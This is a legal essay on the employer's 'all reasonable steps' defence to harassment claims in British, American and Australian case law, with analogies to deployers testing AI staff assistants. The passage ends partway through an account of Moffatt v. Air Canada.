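Cost rarely excuses an employer that skipped a training session, because training is cheap. Joseph England notes that the panel would consider cost and practicality only "when appropriate". Employment Law Worldview adds that tribunals have traditionally been reluctant to put a price on preventing discrimination, and that an employer which refused to pay for a useful measure could expect harsh treatment.

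Allay had no good argument that more training would have been too expensive or futile, and it had weakened its position by retraining Pearson. The panel said of that decision, "They must have thought that it was likely to be effective." The inference is fair, but an employer may hesitate to correct a fault if the correction becomes evidence against it. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use later repairs to prove negligence, partly for that reason. Still, an employer in Allay's position would be unwise to do nothing. If Pearson had abused somebody else, Allay would have had to explain why it had not retrained him after its own investigation confirmed the first complaint.

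### What later harassment reveals about training

Harassment after training does not by itself prove that the training was inadequate. The panel accepted that an employee might receive good training, be "contemptuous of it" and continue to harass. If the employer did not know about the continuing harassment, the defence might succeed.

At Allay, however, the training had failed with several people. It had told staff what to do if they heard unacceptable remarks, but the two colleagues and the manager did not do it. The panel thought that harassment after training could be some evidence that the training was poor, even if managers had not known about it at the time, and stronger evidence if employees other than the harasser had also failed to understand the training or act on it.

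If managers learn that harassment is continuing, this can put the employer on notice that it needs to renew the training, and it must then act even if the next session is not yet due. Employment Law Worldview considers that managers' knowledge defeated Allay's defence, and that Gehlen might well have lost if they had stopped the harassment when it began. That probably gives too much weight to what managers knew. Gehlen complained to the manager only in August 2017, after about ten months of remarks. The age and quality of the training better explain why Allay was liable for the earlier months.

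The panel also cared about how an employer delivers its training, since thorough and forceful sessions are more likely to work, and to keep working, than brief and superficial ones. It imagined a superficial session in which an employer gathered its staff and said "here is your harassment training, don't harass people, now everyone back to work". In Pinsent Masons' *'Expect discrimination training to be scrutinised by tribunals'*, the firm's head of client training, Trish Embley, recommends teaching witnesses how to intervene. She observes that some managers seem more anxious about confronting the harasser than about doing nothing.

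### One remark at a Sheffield hospital

Mr Campbell, an employee of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, worked full-time as branch secretary of the trade union UNISON there. Mr Hammond, a domestic assistant at the Trust, wanted to leave the union, but the Trust was still deducting union subscriptions from his wages. The personnel and payroll departments had told him to speak to the union, and he had complained to Mr Campbell several times.

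In October 2020 Hammond went to Campbell's office during a break and asked for his money back. Campbell refused. Hammond left, returned shortly afterwards and lost his temper, calling Campbell a "muppet" several times and then a "monkey", with an expletive each time. Campbell is black and Hammond is white.

The first tribunal accepted that Hammond had said this, but found that he had not said it in the course of his employment. It regarded the argument as a personal dispute about a union he had chosen to join, although it happened on the Trust's premises during his working day. An employer is vicariously liable only for what employees do in the course of employment, so this finding was enough to defeat the claim against the Trust.

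The tribunal added that the Trust would have had a defence in any case, because it had taken four steps. Hammond had attended an induction session about acceptable behaviour and the Trust's values, which included "affording dignity, trust and respect to everyone". At his annual appraisal, the Trust assessed whether he was following those values. It displayed them on posters where he worked. It also required him to attend equality and diversity training every three years, and on 1 October 2020 he had gone through a presentation on the subject in a small group. Lord Fairley, the President of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, who heard the appeal, gives the date of the incident as 12 October in one place and 20 October in another, so Hammond's training was either 11 or 19 days old when the incident happened.

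Campbell's lawyers argued on appeal that the tribunal had repeated the mistake made in *Canniffe* by listing what the Trust did without asking whether the Trust could have done more. The Trust replied that the tribunal had correctly identified the test as "all reasonable steps" and had found that the Trust met it. In *Canniffe*, by contrast, the tribunal had found only that the council took some reasonable steps.

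Lord Fairley upheld the finding that Hammond had not acted in the course of employment. The argument about precautions could therefore no longer affect the result, but he considered it briefly "for completeness" and was not persuaded. The tribunal had not set out the two questions from *Canniffe*, but he thought it clear enough that it had applied the right test. He described its conclusion as "entirely understandable", particularly because nobody had suggested any further step in evidence or argument.

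These remarks were not needed for the result, so later tribunals may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. This is easy to miss because the summary at the top of the judgment lists the point under "Held", alongside the ruling that decided the appeal.

### A comment about a colleague's hair

An employer relied on the defence more directly in *Miss O A Ajiga v Hertfordshire Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust*, an Employment Tribunal case summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Miss Ajiga, a Nigerian health care assistant, worked shifts for the Trust through an agency. A nurse employed by the Trust compared Miss Ajiga's hair to the coronavirus. Miss Ajiga complained, and the Trust investigated, found the nurse guilty of gross misconduct and demoted her from Band 7 to Band 5 on the NHS pay scale.

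Miss Ajiga's harassment claim succeeded against the nurse but failed against the Trust. The tribunal decided that the Trust could not reasonably have done more to prevent the incident. The Trust had given the nurse equality and diversity training, including refresher training, and she knew that discrimination could be a disciplinary offence. Its harassment policy also gave examples of forbidden behaviour, including insults, "inappropriate jokes" and ridicule. A nurse who read that list would have had fair warning not to joke about a colleague's hair, whereas Pearson would have learned very little from Allay's policies.

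The tribunal also emphasised the demotion as a sign that the Trust took the matter seriously. The demotion came too late to prevent the remark, but it can be evidence of the Trust's attitude to discipline beforehand. An employer that demotes a nurse by two bands for one comment probably meant what its policy said about discipline, and its staff may have known that.

Allay's retraining of the harasser, however, counted against it, whereas the Trust's punishment of the harasser counted in its favour. Each inference is reasonable on its own, since retraining suggests that the earlier training was inadequate and punishment suggests that the employee already knew the rule. But an employer that noticed the pattern might prefer to blame an individual rather than examine its own precautions.

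The nurse had also faced a similar allegation the previous year. Baker McKenzie notes that nobody had complained about the earlier incident, and suggests that the tribunal may have doubted how far training could influence her. If the Trust discovered the incident only during its investigation, it could not have acted on it sooner. If managers had known about it at the time, Miss Ajiga would have had a good argument, based on *Gehlen*, that they should have done something, such as warning the nurse or supervising her more closely, even if they thought another course would be useless.

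*Ajiga* is a first-instance decision, so it does not bind other tribunals.

### Why the employers' results differed

The age of the training is the most obvious difference between the cases, but it explains less than it seems to. Hammond had attended a session within the previous three weeks, while Pearson's training was at least 20 months old throughout the period of harassment. But the Sheffield trust repeated its training only every three years. If Hammond had lost his temper a month earlier, and the trust had kept to its schedule, his last session would have been almost three years old, which is older than Pearson's ever was while Gehlen worked at Allay.

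The panel in *Gehlen* did not set a maximum interval between training sessions. It said that a tribunal might need to decide how often an employer should have refreshed its training, but that an employer must do more as soon as the training has clearly failed. The time since the last session is therefore a rough guide to whether staff still remember and follow what they learned, and their behaviour is better evidence. The Sheffield trust could also say that its appraisals and posters had reminded Hammond of its values between sessions.

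Training also has to be relevant to the kind of harassment that occurred. Allay's materials left out race, while the policy in *Ajiga* gave examples close to what the nurse did. *Campbell* fits this pattern less well, because the passages quoted in the judgment refer to dignity, respect and "a positive attitude towards equality and diversity", but not to racial abuse. Perhaps this mattered less because Hammond would have known without training that it was wrong to call a black colleague a monkey. Pearson, by contrast, thought, or at least said, that he was bantering, and specific training is most useful to people who misjudge what is acceptable.

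If a tribunal takes this reasoning too far, more flagrant abuse oddly makes it easier for an employer to say that no training would have helped. Tribunals can avoid that result by also considering discipline, supervision and whether managers intervened, since these may restrain somebody who already knows that he is doing wrong.

Managers' behaviour helps to explain why Allay lost. The company had almost a year to notice and intervene, and when Gehlen finally went to a manager, the manager left him to report the matter himself. In Campbell, Hammond made one racist remark in a brief argument. Stevens & Bolton's *A rare successful case of the “all reasonable steps” defence* (2025) suggests that the result might have been different if Hammond had a history of racist comments that the Trust had not properly dealt with.

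Finally, the tribunal in *Gehlen* could name the missing step, which was refresher training. This was cheap and familiar, and Allay adopted it as soon as its investigation was over. Nobody named a missing step in *Campbell*. A claimant can address this by identifying, at the hearing, specific and affordable precautions that the employer failed to take.

### Whether *Campbell* is too lenient

There is a good argument that it is. The employer is supposed to prove that it took all reasonable steps, and a claimant's failure to think of another one should not count as that proof. *Gehlen* is emphatic about the burden of proof, but Lord Fairley did not discuss it or *Croft*. The first tribunal listed four steps and concluded that these were all the reasonable ones, without saying what else it had considered. Torque Law's *The all reasonable steps defence* quotes much stricter guidance, under which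 an employer succeeds only if "there were no further steps that they could have been expected to take".

Further steps are also easy to think of. Georgia Blesson, a trainee solicitor writing in Local Government Lawyer, mentions more frequent training, better ways of reporting harassment and clearer expectations about behaviour. The law firm MFMac's *Employer took 'all reasonable steps' to prevent racial harassment of an employee* (2025) summarises the basic steps in the Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance. They include assessing the risk of harassment and dealing effectively with complaints, neither of which is among the four steps the tribunal listed.

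Hammond had been going back and forth between the Trust and the union while the deductions continued. The Trust could also have had someone in payroll or personnel help settle the matter before he became so angry. This argument would have been weak unless the Trust had some reason to expect abuse, but the tribunal could at least have considered it.

However, a tribunal can decide only on the evidence and arguments it hears. The precautions an employer might conceivably take are endless, and the defence would be worthless if the employer had to disprove the need for each one. A workable approach would be for the claimant to identify a plausible missing step and for the employer then to prove either that it took the step or that omitting it was reasonable. The employer would still bear the burden of proof but would not have to guess which steps will be in dispute.

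Lord Fairley's role was also limited, because he had to decide only whether the first tribunal had made an error of law, not whether he would have reached the same conclusion. Stevens & Bolton finds it difficult to see what else could have prevented a one-off incident of this kind. If recent training, annual appraisals and regular reminders were not enough in a case of a single outburst, very few employers could use the defence. Employers already seem to use it rarely, and MFMac cites anecdotal evidence from a parliamentary committee that this is partly because they are unsure what the standard requires.

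On balance, the tribunal's conclusion is defensible given how the parties argued the case, but other employers should not treat the four steps as a checklist. Crossland Solicitors' *Discrimination and the 'all reasonable steps' defence* is more confident, saying that employers who take the same steps, assess their risks and act proactively "should avoid liability". That claim is too strong to rest on one paragraph that did not affect the result, on a point where nobody proposed an alternative. Blesson is more accurate in warning that the decision does not offer an easy way out of liability, because it rested on the evidence and issues before that tribunal.

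Future claimants' lawyers will have read *Campbell* and will list the steps the employer missed. An employer can prepare by keeping records of what it taught, to whom and when. Employment Law Worldview also recommends a written review, perhaps once a year, of whether the employer could do more, provided that it acts on the answer. The review would give the tribunal evidence on that question, which went unexplored in *Campbell*.

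### When a chatbot test goes stale

No tribunal has applied these cases to an AI system, but a deployer's test of its staff assistant could become out of date, much as Allay's training did. The cause would usually be a change in the system or its use rather than the passage of time. A two-year-old test may still be a fair guide to a system that has stayed the same, while last month's test may be out of date if the supplier has since replaced the model, the deployer has rewritten the system prompt, or staff have begun using the assistant for different work. Hostile output after the test would be a warning that the deployer needed to test again, as the remarks at Allay were a warning about its training. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because training and testing work differently. An employee can understand training and choose to ignore it, and *Gehlen* leaves room to excuse an employer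 whose well-trained employee does exactly that. A test only gives the deployer information, and it prevents nothing until somebody uses the results to correct the system, restrict it or decide against buying it. Because a test teaches the assistant nothing, a deployer whose assistant abused a worker after passing one would have to show that the test resembled the way staff really used the system, and that the deployer had dealt with whatever the test revealed.

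## Policies that existed only on paper: the Racine restaurant case and Richardson v Oracle

Allay's policies left out the kind of harassment that Mr Gehlen suffered, so his colleagues would have learned little from reading them. In *E.E.O.C. v. Management Hospitality of Racine, Inc* (2012), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a pancake restaurant where an assistant manager had harassed two teenage waitresses. The restaurant's policy forbade exactly this, but its managers ignored complaints and its staff could not get a copy of the policy. The Federal Court of Australia also ruled against the employer in *Richardson v Oracle Corporation Australia Pty Limited* (2013), a software company that trained its staff every two years and investigated complaints promptly, but used one online course for the whole world.

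### The two parts of the American defence

The American Faragher/Ellerth defence came from two cases in 1998. For more than a year, Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman at Burlington Industries, had put up with a manager's sexual remarks and threats to her prospects. He never carried out the threats, and she never used the complaint procedure, although she knew that Burlington had a policy. In the other case, the lifeguards in Boca Raton had never received their employer's policy.

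The Supreme Court saw a good argument for making employers liable whenever a supervisor creates a hostile environment, because a supervisor's authority makes it harder for a subordinate to object or walk away. But it had already ruled in 1986 that employers are not automatically liable for harassment by supervisors, and it thought Title VII's main aim was to prevent harm rather than to compensate for it. It therefore allowed employers a defence if they took reasonable care and the worker unreasonably failed to use the help on offer or otherwise avoid harm. The second condition resembles the ordinary rule that injured people cannot recover losses they could reasonably have avoided.

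The employer needs both parts of the defence, so a worker who complains at once can in principle defeat it, however careful the employer was. Some courts have resisted that result. In *McCurdy v. Arkansas State Police* (2004), the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states excused an employer that had reacted promptly to a single incident, even though the worker had reported it without delay.

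The defence more often succeeds against workers who never complained. The Supreme Court said that a worker's unreasonable failure to use a complaint procedure will normally satisfy the second part of the defence. In 2016 the co-chairs of an EEOC task force reported that about three in four people who had experienced harassment at work had never spoken about it to a supervisor, manager or union representative. An employer can therefore benefit in court from a complaint procedure that hardly anybody uses, and may have little reason to find out why. A court can counteract this by asking whether the procedure would have worked for someone who tried it, as two people had in Racine.

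### Zero tolerance at a pancake restaurant

Salauddin Janmohammed owned 21 International House of Pancakes restaurants, including the one in Racine, Wisconsin. His wife, Victoria, owned the management company that wrote the restaurants' harassment policy and hired their district managers. At trial she called it a "zero tolerance" policy and added, "We don't even tolerate somebody not investigating."

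New staff watched a video about sexual harassment, then read and signed the policy. By signing, they promised to report improper behaviour to "my manager or company representative". The restaurant locked the signed copies in a filing cabinet, and waitresses needed a manager's permission to see them. The video covered the complaint procedure, but the restaurant had no printed version of the procedure.

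The chain's head office had also told every restaurant to put up a poster of telephone numbers for crises such as an armed robbery, a flood or an earthquake. The poster listed a "discrimination claim" under other emergencies. Neither waitress remembered seeing the poster.

Katrina Shisler had worked at the restaurant in 2004 and returned on 3 March 2005. She testified that an assistant manager, Rosalio Gutierrez, made sexual remarks to her on every shift they shared and later groped her. On 18 March she and two other waitresses complained to another assistant manager, Nadia Del Rio, who called them "silly girls". Nine days later Shisler went to the general manager, Michelle Dahl, who brushed the complaint aside and ended the conversation. The following week Dahl fired her for breaking a rule about coupons.

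Michelle Powell worked with Gutierrez about once a week. He propositioned her, pressed himself against her in a storeroom and gave her harder tasks when she objected. She complained to Dahl in the first week of April, and Dahl promised to take care of it. A week later Del Rio asked Powell whether Gutierrez was behaving inappropriately. Powell said he was, but Del Rio did not pass this on. When Powell complained to Dahl again at the end of the month, Dahl said she "didn't need to hear it".

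The company began an investigation only after Shisler's lawyer hired a private investigator, who interviewed staff in May. Gutierrez resigned on 21 May. Two days later Del Rio told the district manager, Steve Smith, about the investigator's questions, and Smith began his own inquiries. He concluded that Dahl should have acted on the complaints, and dismissed her.

The EEOC sued on behalf of both women. In November 2009 a jury awarded Shisler $1,000 and Powell $4,000 in compensation, and gave Powell another $100,000 in punitive damages. The jury rejected Shisler's claim that Dahl had dismissed her for complaining.

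### Why the restaurant's defence failed

On appeal, the Seventh Circuit had to decide only whether a rational jury could have reached this verdict. It accepted that a rational jury could also have found that the employer took reasonable care, given the policy, Smith's investigation and Dahl's dismissal. The court would presumably have let that verdict stand too, so the ruling is a little less damning than it first appears.

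But the judges found plenty of evidence to support the jury. A policy has to be reasonably effective in practice as well as on paper, and every manager at the restaurant had failed to follow this one. Gutierrez was the harasser. Del Rio and Dahl both knew they had to report complaints to senior management, but neither did. Del Rio explained that Powell had not seemed afraid of him. Smith had done little about a complaint in 2004, when Shisler told him in writing that a previous general manager was harassing another waitress. Dahl also testified that Smith had made a sexual comment about a photograph of her teenage daughter. Gutierrez, who said he had heard it, kept quiet because he feared for his job.

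Training had not helped much. Del Rio was in charge of introducing new staff to the policy, but she had received no further harassment training when she became a manager. Gutierrez and Dahl had received managers' training and ignored it. The court thought a jury could reasonably call the policy's protections "illusory".

The employer's claim to have acted promptly depended on counting from the day Smith heard about the investigator, when he began his inquiries. By then, 66 days had passed since Shisler's first complaint. Under the policy, staff could properly complain to Del Rio or Dahl, as Victoria Janmohammed confirmed at the trial. The employer had chosen them to receive complaints, so it could not ignore the weeks during which they did nothing.

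The judges also criticised the policy's text for giving no name or telephone number for complaints. They relied on their 2007 decision in *EEOC v. V & J Foods*, another case about a teenager in a restaurant, which held that an employer that chooses to hire teenagers must have procedures that an average teenager can understand. The crisis poster did not make up for this omission, because a waitress could not tell from it which of the company's numbers to ring about harassment.

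There was similar evidence against the employer's argument that both women should have gone to Smith. They had complained to the people named in the policy. Shisler also had a reason to avoid Smith. After she complained to him in 2004, the general manager started giving her the worst sections of the restaurant and made remarks suggesting that he knew what her letter said. Powell could have tried Smith after Dahl refused to listen, but Gutierrez resigned only three or four weeks later, and the court did not think a jury had to find such a short delay unreasonable.

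### Punitive damages and the good-faith rule

A worker can win punitive damages under Title VII only if the employer discriminated with malice or with reckless indifference to her federally protected rights. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999). The worker must show that someone with managerial authority, acting in the course of the job, discriminated against her despite perceiving a risk that doing so broke federal law. Even then, the employer can avoid punitive damages for the manager's conduct by showing that it made good-faith efforts to comply with the law.

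The restaurant disputed only whether it had acted in good faith, and called itself a "textbook example" of a responsible employer. The Seventh Circuit replied that a written policy is relevant to good faith but does not establish it. It quoted its earlier warning that if a written policy were enough, employers would have a reason to adopt policies but none to enforce them.

The Racine policy required new staff to acknowledge "the severity of knowingly making false accusations" of harassment. Victoria Janmohammed testified that this wording was added after a server at one of her husband's restaurants had sued him for sexual harassment. She denied that the lawsuit was the reason, but the jury could disbelieve her and conclude that the purpose was to discourage complaints.

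The policy was also kept in a locked cabinet, so a waitress who wanted to check how to complain might have had to ask the man she was complaining about for the key. The court had already held in *V & J Foods* that a policy is unreasonable as a matter of law if it does not assure workers that they can bypass a harassing supervisor.

Both defences depended largely on the same facts in this case, but their requirements differ slightly. An employer that honestly tried to prevent harassment but did so incompetently would have a fair chance of avoiding punitive damages under *Kolstad* while remaining liable for compensation. Racine's managers had failed so consistently, and the policy's wording looked so self-serving, that the employer lost on both defences.

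Title VII limits damages according to the size of the employer, and the $100,000 award exceeded the $50,000 limit for a small one. The trial judge had allowed the full amount by treating the wife's management company, which managed at least 201 people, as an employer too. The appeal court reversed that ruling because the judge had introduced a new theory of the company's liability after the trial, and it sent the question of the limit back to him. The restaurant company had meanwhile dissolved, and the trial judge had held Janmohammed personally responsible for its debt only up to the $15,000 he had received from the sale of its assets. Unless the management company was found liable, the two women might have collected very little of the $105,000.

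### The EEOC's withdrawn guidance

The EEOC's vote on 22 January 2026 to rescind its 2024 harassment guidance did not affect any of these rulings. The defences in *Faragher*, *Ellerth* and *Kolstad* come from the Supreme Court's interpretation of federal statutes, which an agency vote cannot change. Paretti, in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment*, points out that the guidance never had the force of law and that state laws against harassment still apply.

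Employers have nonetheless lost useful guidance. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections* (2026), it ran to nearly 200 pages, with more than 70 examples. It also described the features of an effective policy, including wording that workers can understand, more than one way to complain, and contact details for the people who receive complaints. The Racine policy would have failed on most of these points.

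The political dispute was over the sections on gender identity. Andrea Lucas, the commission's chair, objected to them, and a federal court in Texas had already struck them out in May 2025. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against rescission, said the majority could have removed the disputed passages and kept the rest. Craig Leen, a lawyer who served in the Labor Department during President Trump's first term, told NPR that about 95% of the subject is uncontroversial and that he hoped the agency would reissue guidance on that part. Paretti thought it was unclear whether or when it would.

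Small firms without lawyers will probably miss the guidance most. But an employer that followed it fully could still lose, because courts decide what reasonable care requires. A lawyer advising a small firm now has to work from judgments like *Racine*.

### Oracle's global course

Rebecca Richardson managed consulting projects for Oracle in Sydney. In April 2008 she joined a team in Melbourne that was bidding for a large contract with ANZ Bank, and clashed with the sales representative, Randol Tucker. At one of their first meetings he told her in front of colleagues that the two of them fought so much they must have been married in a previous life. A few days later he speculated, again in public, about their sex life in that marriage. She described eleven incidents over about seven months, which alternated between public mockery and private propositions. Tucker called some of his remarks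 "blue banter". Justice Robert Buchanan found that Tucker had sexually harassed her and that his conduct was "persistent and ultimately callous".

Oracle was liable for Tucker's conduct under section 106 of Australia's Sex Discrimination Act 1984 unless it had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The British defence uses the same phrase, and in both countries the employer has to prove the defence. Buchanan thought the test was obviously hard to satisfy and that Parliament had probably meant it to be.

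Oracle had a better record than the restaurant in Racine. Every employee received a code of conduct that prohibited harassment, encouraged staff to report it and promised to protect them from retaliation. Employees also had to complete an online course on sexual harassment every two years. Tucker had completed it in October 2007, about six months before his first remark. When Richardson complained in November 2008, Oracle investigated within weeks and gave Tucker a first and final warning, the most serious penalty short of dismissal. The judge accepted that these facts gave some support to Oracle's case.

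Richardson's lawyers criticised the course because it used yes/no questions and let employees change wrong answers, so they could finish it without paying attention. They also objected that nobody had taught the subject face to face. Buchanan rejected both criticisms because Richardson and Tucker were well-educated adults whom Oracle trusted with large sums of money, and Oracle did not have to assume that they would treat the course as a joke. The American judges had also considered who the employees were, and they expected more of the employer because it employed teenagers.

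Oracle lost because its training course did not clearly state that sexual harassment was unlawful, refer to the Australian legislation or warn that the employer could be liable as well. Oracle had designed the course in the United States around "global standards" of behaviour at work, and it taught Australian employees that the company prohibited sexual harassment. A 2004 code of practice for employers from Australia's human rights commission had recommended including the three missing points.

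Buchanan considered each of them a significant addition to a company rule, however firmly worded. An employee who knows that harassment is against the law has a further reason to take the rule seriously. If he also knows that his employer may have to pay for what he does, he can see why the company would enforce the rule.

In November 2008 Oracle introduced a new Australian policy with compulsory face-to-face training. It wanted to qualify as an "employer of choice" for women and was not responding to Richardson's complaint, but a personnel director told a colleague that the company had been "falling way short of legislative requirements and best practice". The judge inferred that Oracle could easily have made the same changes before April. As in *Gehlen*, a later improvement helped to show which step the employer had missed.

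### Whether the missing words mattered

Buchanan treated the omission of "important and easily included" material as enough to defeat the defence. He did not find that the missing sentence about Australian law would probably have changed Tucker's behaviour, and it is fair to doubt that it would have. Tucker ignored Richardson's repeated and very plain refusals, and he later lied to Oracle's investigator.

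That is consistent with the British approach, under which an employer cannot excuse omitting a reasonable step by showing that this harasser would have ignored it. It also suits a defence that applies to the whole workforce, because other employees might have responded to the warning, which would have cost Oracle almost nothing to add.

An employer could satisfy the ruling too easily. Oracle could have met the judge's specific criticisms by adding three sentences to its course, and an employee might have clicked past those sentences as quickly as all the others. Two colleagues had apparently failed to report what they knew about Tucker, and Oracle neither reminded them of their responsibilities nor disciplined them. Buchanan did not think the evidence showed that Oracle should have done either. The appeal panel in *Gehlen* took a similar failure by colleagues much more seriously, and in *Racine*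 the managers' failures were the strongest evidence against the employer. A tribunal will learn more about whether a policy works from such failures than from the wording of a course.

However, Buchanan expressly declined to decide whether Oracle's new policy was adequate, and he did not hold that an employer would succeed if it added the missing statements.

### The appeal on damages

Buchanan awarded Richardson $18,000 (Australian). She appealed, and in *Richardson v Oracle Corporation Australia Pty Ltd* (2014) three judges of the Federal Court of Australia raised the amount to $130,000. Of this, $100,000 was for distress, psychological injury and the damage to her relationship with her partner. They awarded the other $30,000 because they held that Tucker's harassment had caused her to leave Oracle for a lower-paid job. The appeal did not reopen whether Oracle had taken all reasonable steps.

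The original award was within the usual range for distress caused by sexual harassment, $12,000 to $20,000, which had hardly changed since 2000. Justice Susan Kenny compared these sums with awards for psychological harm in other kinds of case, including $250,000 to a police officer and $300,000 to a bookshop worker whose employers had negligently exposed them to bullying. Both had suffered worse injuries than Richardson, but Kenny saw no reason in principle to value suffering less because the mistreatment was sexual. She concluded that the usual range no longer reflected what the community thought such suffering was worth.

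Richardson's lawyers had also argued that low awards undermined respect for the law. Kenny rejected that argument because damages in these cases exist only to compensate, so, unlike the punitive award in *Racine*, the sum did not depend on how badly Oracle had behaved. The award still made a defective training course considerably more expensive. An employer that didn't adapt its global course for a particular country now risked a six-figure award, while adapting the course cost no more than before.

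### Australia's positive duty

Under section 106, a court examines an employer's precautions only after someone has been harassed and has sued. In December 2022 Australia added section 47C to the same Act, creating a positive duty that applies whether or not anyone has complained. Employers must take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate, as far as possible, sexual harassment, sex discrimination, workplace environments that are hostile on the ground of sex, and victimisation of people who complain. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the business's size and resources and the cost of each measure. The duty does not cover racial harassment.

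The Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to enforce the duty since December 2023. If it reasonably suspects a breach, it can open an inquiry, issue a compliance notice and ask a court to order the employer to obey. A worker cannot sue for a breach of the duty alone, and the same is true of Britain's duty to prevent sexual harassment.

This arrangement removes some of the incentive to keep a policy only for use in litigation. A regulator can ask, before a worker has been hurt, how many complaints an employer has received, what it did about them and whether staff trust the procedure. In its guidelines, the commission expects employers to assess risks, consult workers and check whether their measures are working. Officials taking that approach would probably have paid less attention than Buchanan did to the missing paragraph about Australian law, and more to the colleagues who heard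 Tucker's remarks and kept quiet.

The positive duty has not replaced the older defence. An employer whose employee harasses a colleague still has to prove that it took all reasonable steps, and a clean inspection would be helpful but not conclusive evidence. A regulator with limited staff will visit very few workplaces, so the duty's practical effect depends on how seriously employers take the small chance of an inquiry.

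### Whether courts give policies too much credit

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, argued that outcomes like the one in *Racine* are too rare. On her account, personnel managers and their lawyers respond to vague laws by creating policies, complaint procedures and training courses that look like compliance. As these become common, judges start to see them as what a responsible employer does, and eventually treat their existence as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations the law regulates help to define what it requires.

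She and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They sampled about a thousand federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how each judge handled the employer's internal procedures. A judge might mention a procedure, treat it as relevant to the outcome, or defer to it. Deferring meant inferring from the procedure's presence that the employer had complied, without examining whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the claimant had little power or support, and when the judge had to decide something that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

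This is good evidence of a trend in what judges wrote, but it has limits as a criticism of the courts. A judge may have considered how well a procedure worked without saying so in the opinion. Employers with obviously useless procedures probably settle more of their cases, so a growing share of the employers who reach judgment would have procedures that are at least plausible. The sample also ends a year after *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so it shows little about how courts have applied that defence since.

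*Racine* supports both sides to some extent. The judges refused to accept a signed form as proof of anything and examined what each manager had done. But the women needed a trial, a federal agency to represent them and evidence from a private investigator who began gathering it while the harasser still worked there. In many American cases, a judge decides before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the worker. If the judge gives a policy too much credit at that stage, the case ends and no jury hears how the policy worked in practice.

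### Whether harassment training works

Courts and regulators usually assume that training reduces harassment. This is hard to check because most victims do not report harassment, and a good course may lead more of them to do so. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that the training had either failed or succeeded.

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev measured the effects of harassment programmes indirectly. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so a programme that reduces it should help a company keep women who are managers or might become managers. Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 American companies from 1971 to 2002. They combined the companies' annual reports to the government on the make-up of their workforce with a survey about when each had introduced its harassment programmes. This let them compare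 each company before and after it introduced a programme, while allowing for trends that affected all the companies.

Training for ordinary employees, which mostly consisted of lists of forbidden behaviour, reduced the number of women managers. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the two put the fall at more than 5% for white women over several years, with no clear gain or loss for other women. That is a relative change, so a group that had made up 20% of managers would drop to about 19%. Formal complaint procedures also preceded a decline in women managers. Training for managers increased their number, by about 6% for white women and 5% for Black women.

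Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to how the courses treat participants. Men who sit through a list of prohibitions feel accused and may become resentful, whereas managers learn to recognise trouble and intervene, so their course treats them as part of the solution. An older study of one American university, by Shereen Bingham and Lisa Scherer (2001), found something similar in what people said about harassment. Staff who had attended a short course knew more about the subject than those who had not. But the men who had attended were less likely than other men to regard pressuring a subordinate for sex as harassment, less willing to report it and more inclined to blame the victim.

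The evidence from the 805 companies uses the share of women among managers as a rough measure of harassment, but that share also depends on recruitment, promotion and childcare. Companies do not introduce programmes at random. One that sets up a complaint procedure after a scandal may lose women because of the scandal, and comparing the company with its own past would not correct for that. The data stop in 2002, so they provide little evidence about courses that teach bystanders to step in, which have become more common since.

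Even so, a tribunal should be cautious about assuming that a course for all staff prevents much harassment merely because everyone attended. The finding about managers deserves more weight because the cases support it. Del Rio had no training for her role as a manager and dismissed the first complaint she received. At Allay, the manager who heard about the racist remarks left Gehlen to report them himself. An employer with a limited budget should probably spend it on training the people who receive complaints rather than on another online course for everyone.

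An employer could fairly object that it may be faulted whether it keeps or drops a type of training with discouraging research results. If it drops the training, a court may decide that it omitted a reasonable step, as happened to Allay when it let its training lapse. The sensible course is to keep the training, improve it and collect some evidence of whether staff act on it.

### Acceptable-use policies and suppliers' safety reports

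No court has applied either ruling to an AI system, but both suggest how a deployer's paperwork might fail. Many firms have an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what staff may do with the firm's software. A worker accepts it with a click when she first opens the staff assistant and may never see it again. If she cannot later use it to find out whom to tell about a racist reply, it will help her about as much as the form in Racine's filing cabinet. It may even be less relevant than that form, because it regulates what workers type, not what the assistant produces. A supplier's general safety report resembles Oracle's global course in that the supplier writes it for customers everywhere. It may describe careful tests of the underlying model but omit the harassment law of the country where the deployer operates, the deployer's system prompt and the archives the deployer has connected to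 the assistant. Buchanan's criticism would apply to a deployer that relied on such a report alone. Oracle could have fixed its course with a few sentences, but a deployer would have to test the assistant as its own staff use it and ensure that managers know how to handle complaints about it.

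## Two rulings on care over a chatbot's words: Moffatt v. Air Canada and Walters v. OpenAI

Both rulings concern false statements, not harassment. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, and ChatGPT invented an accusation against a radio host. Neither decision binds a court or tribunal that hears a harassment claim, but both are relevant because each required a decision on whether a company took reasonable care over what its chatbot produced. Nobody appears to have decided that question for hostile output.

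### Wrong advice about a bereavement fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruled on a small claim against the airline. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the airline issued the ticket. But the reply linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not consider such claims after the journey.

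Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

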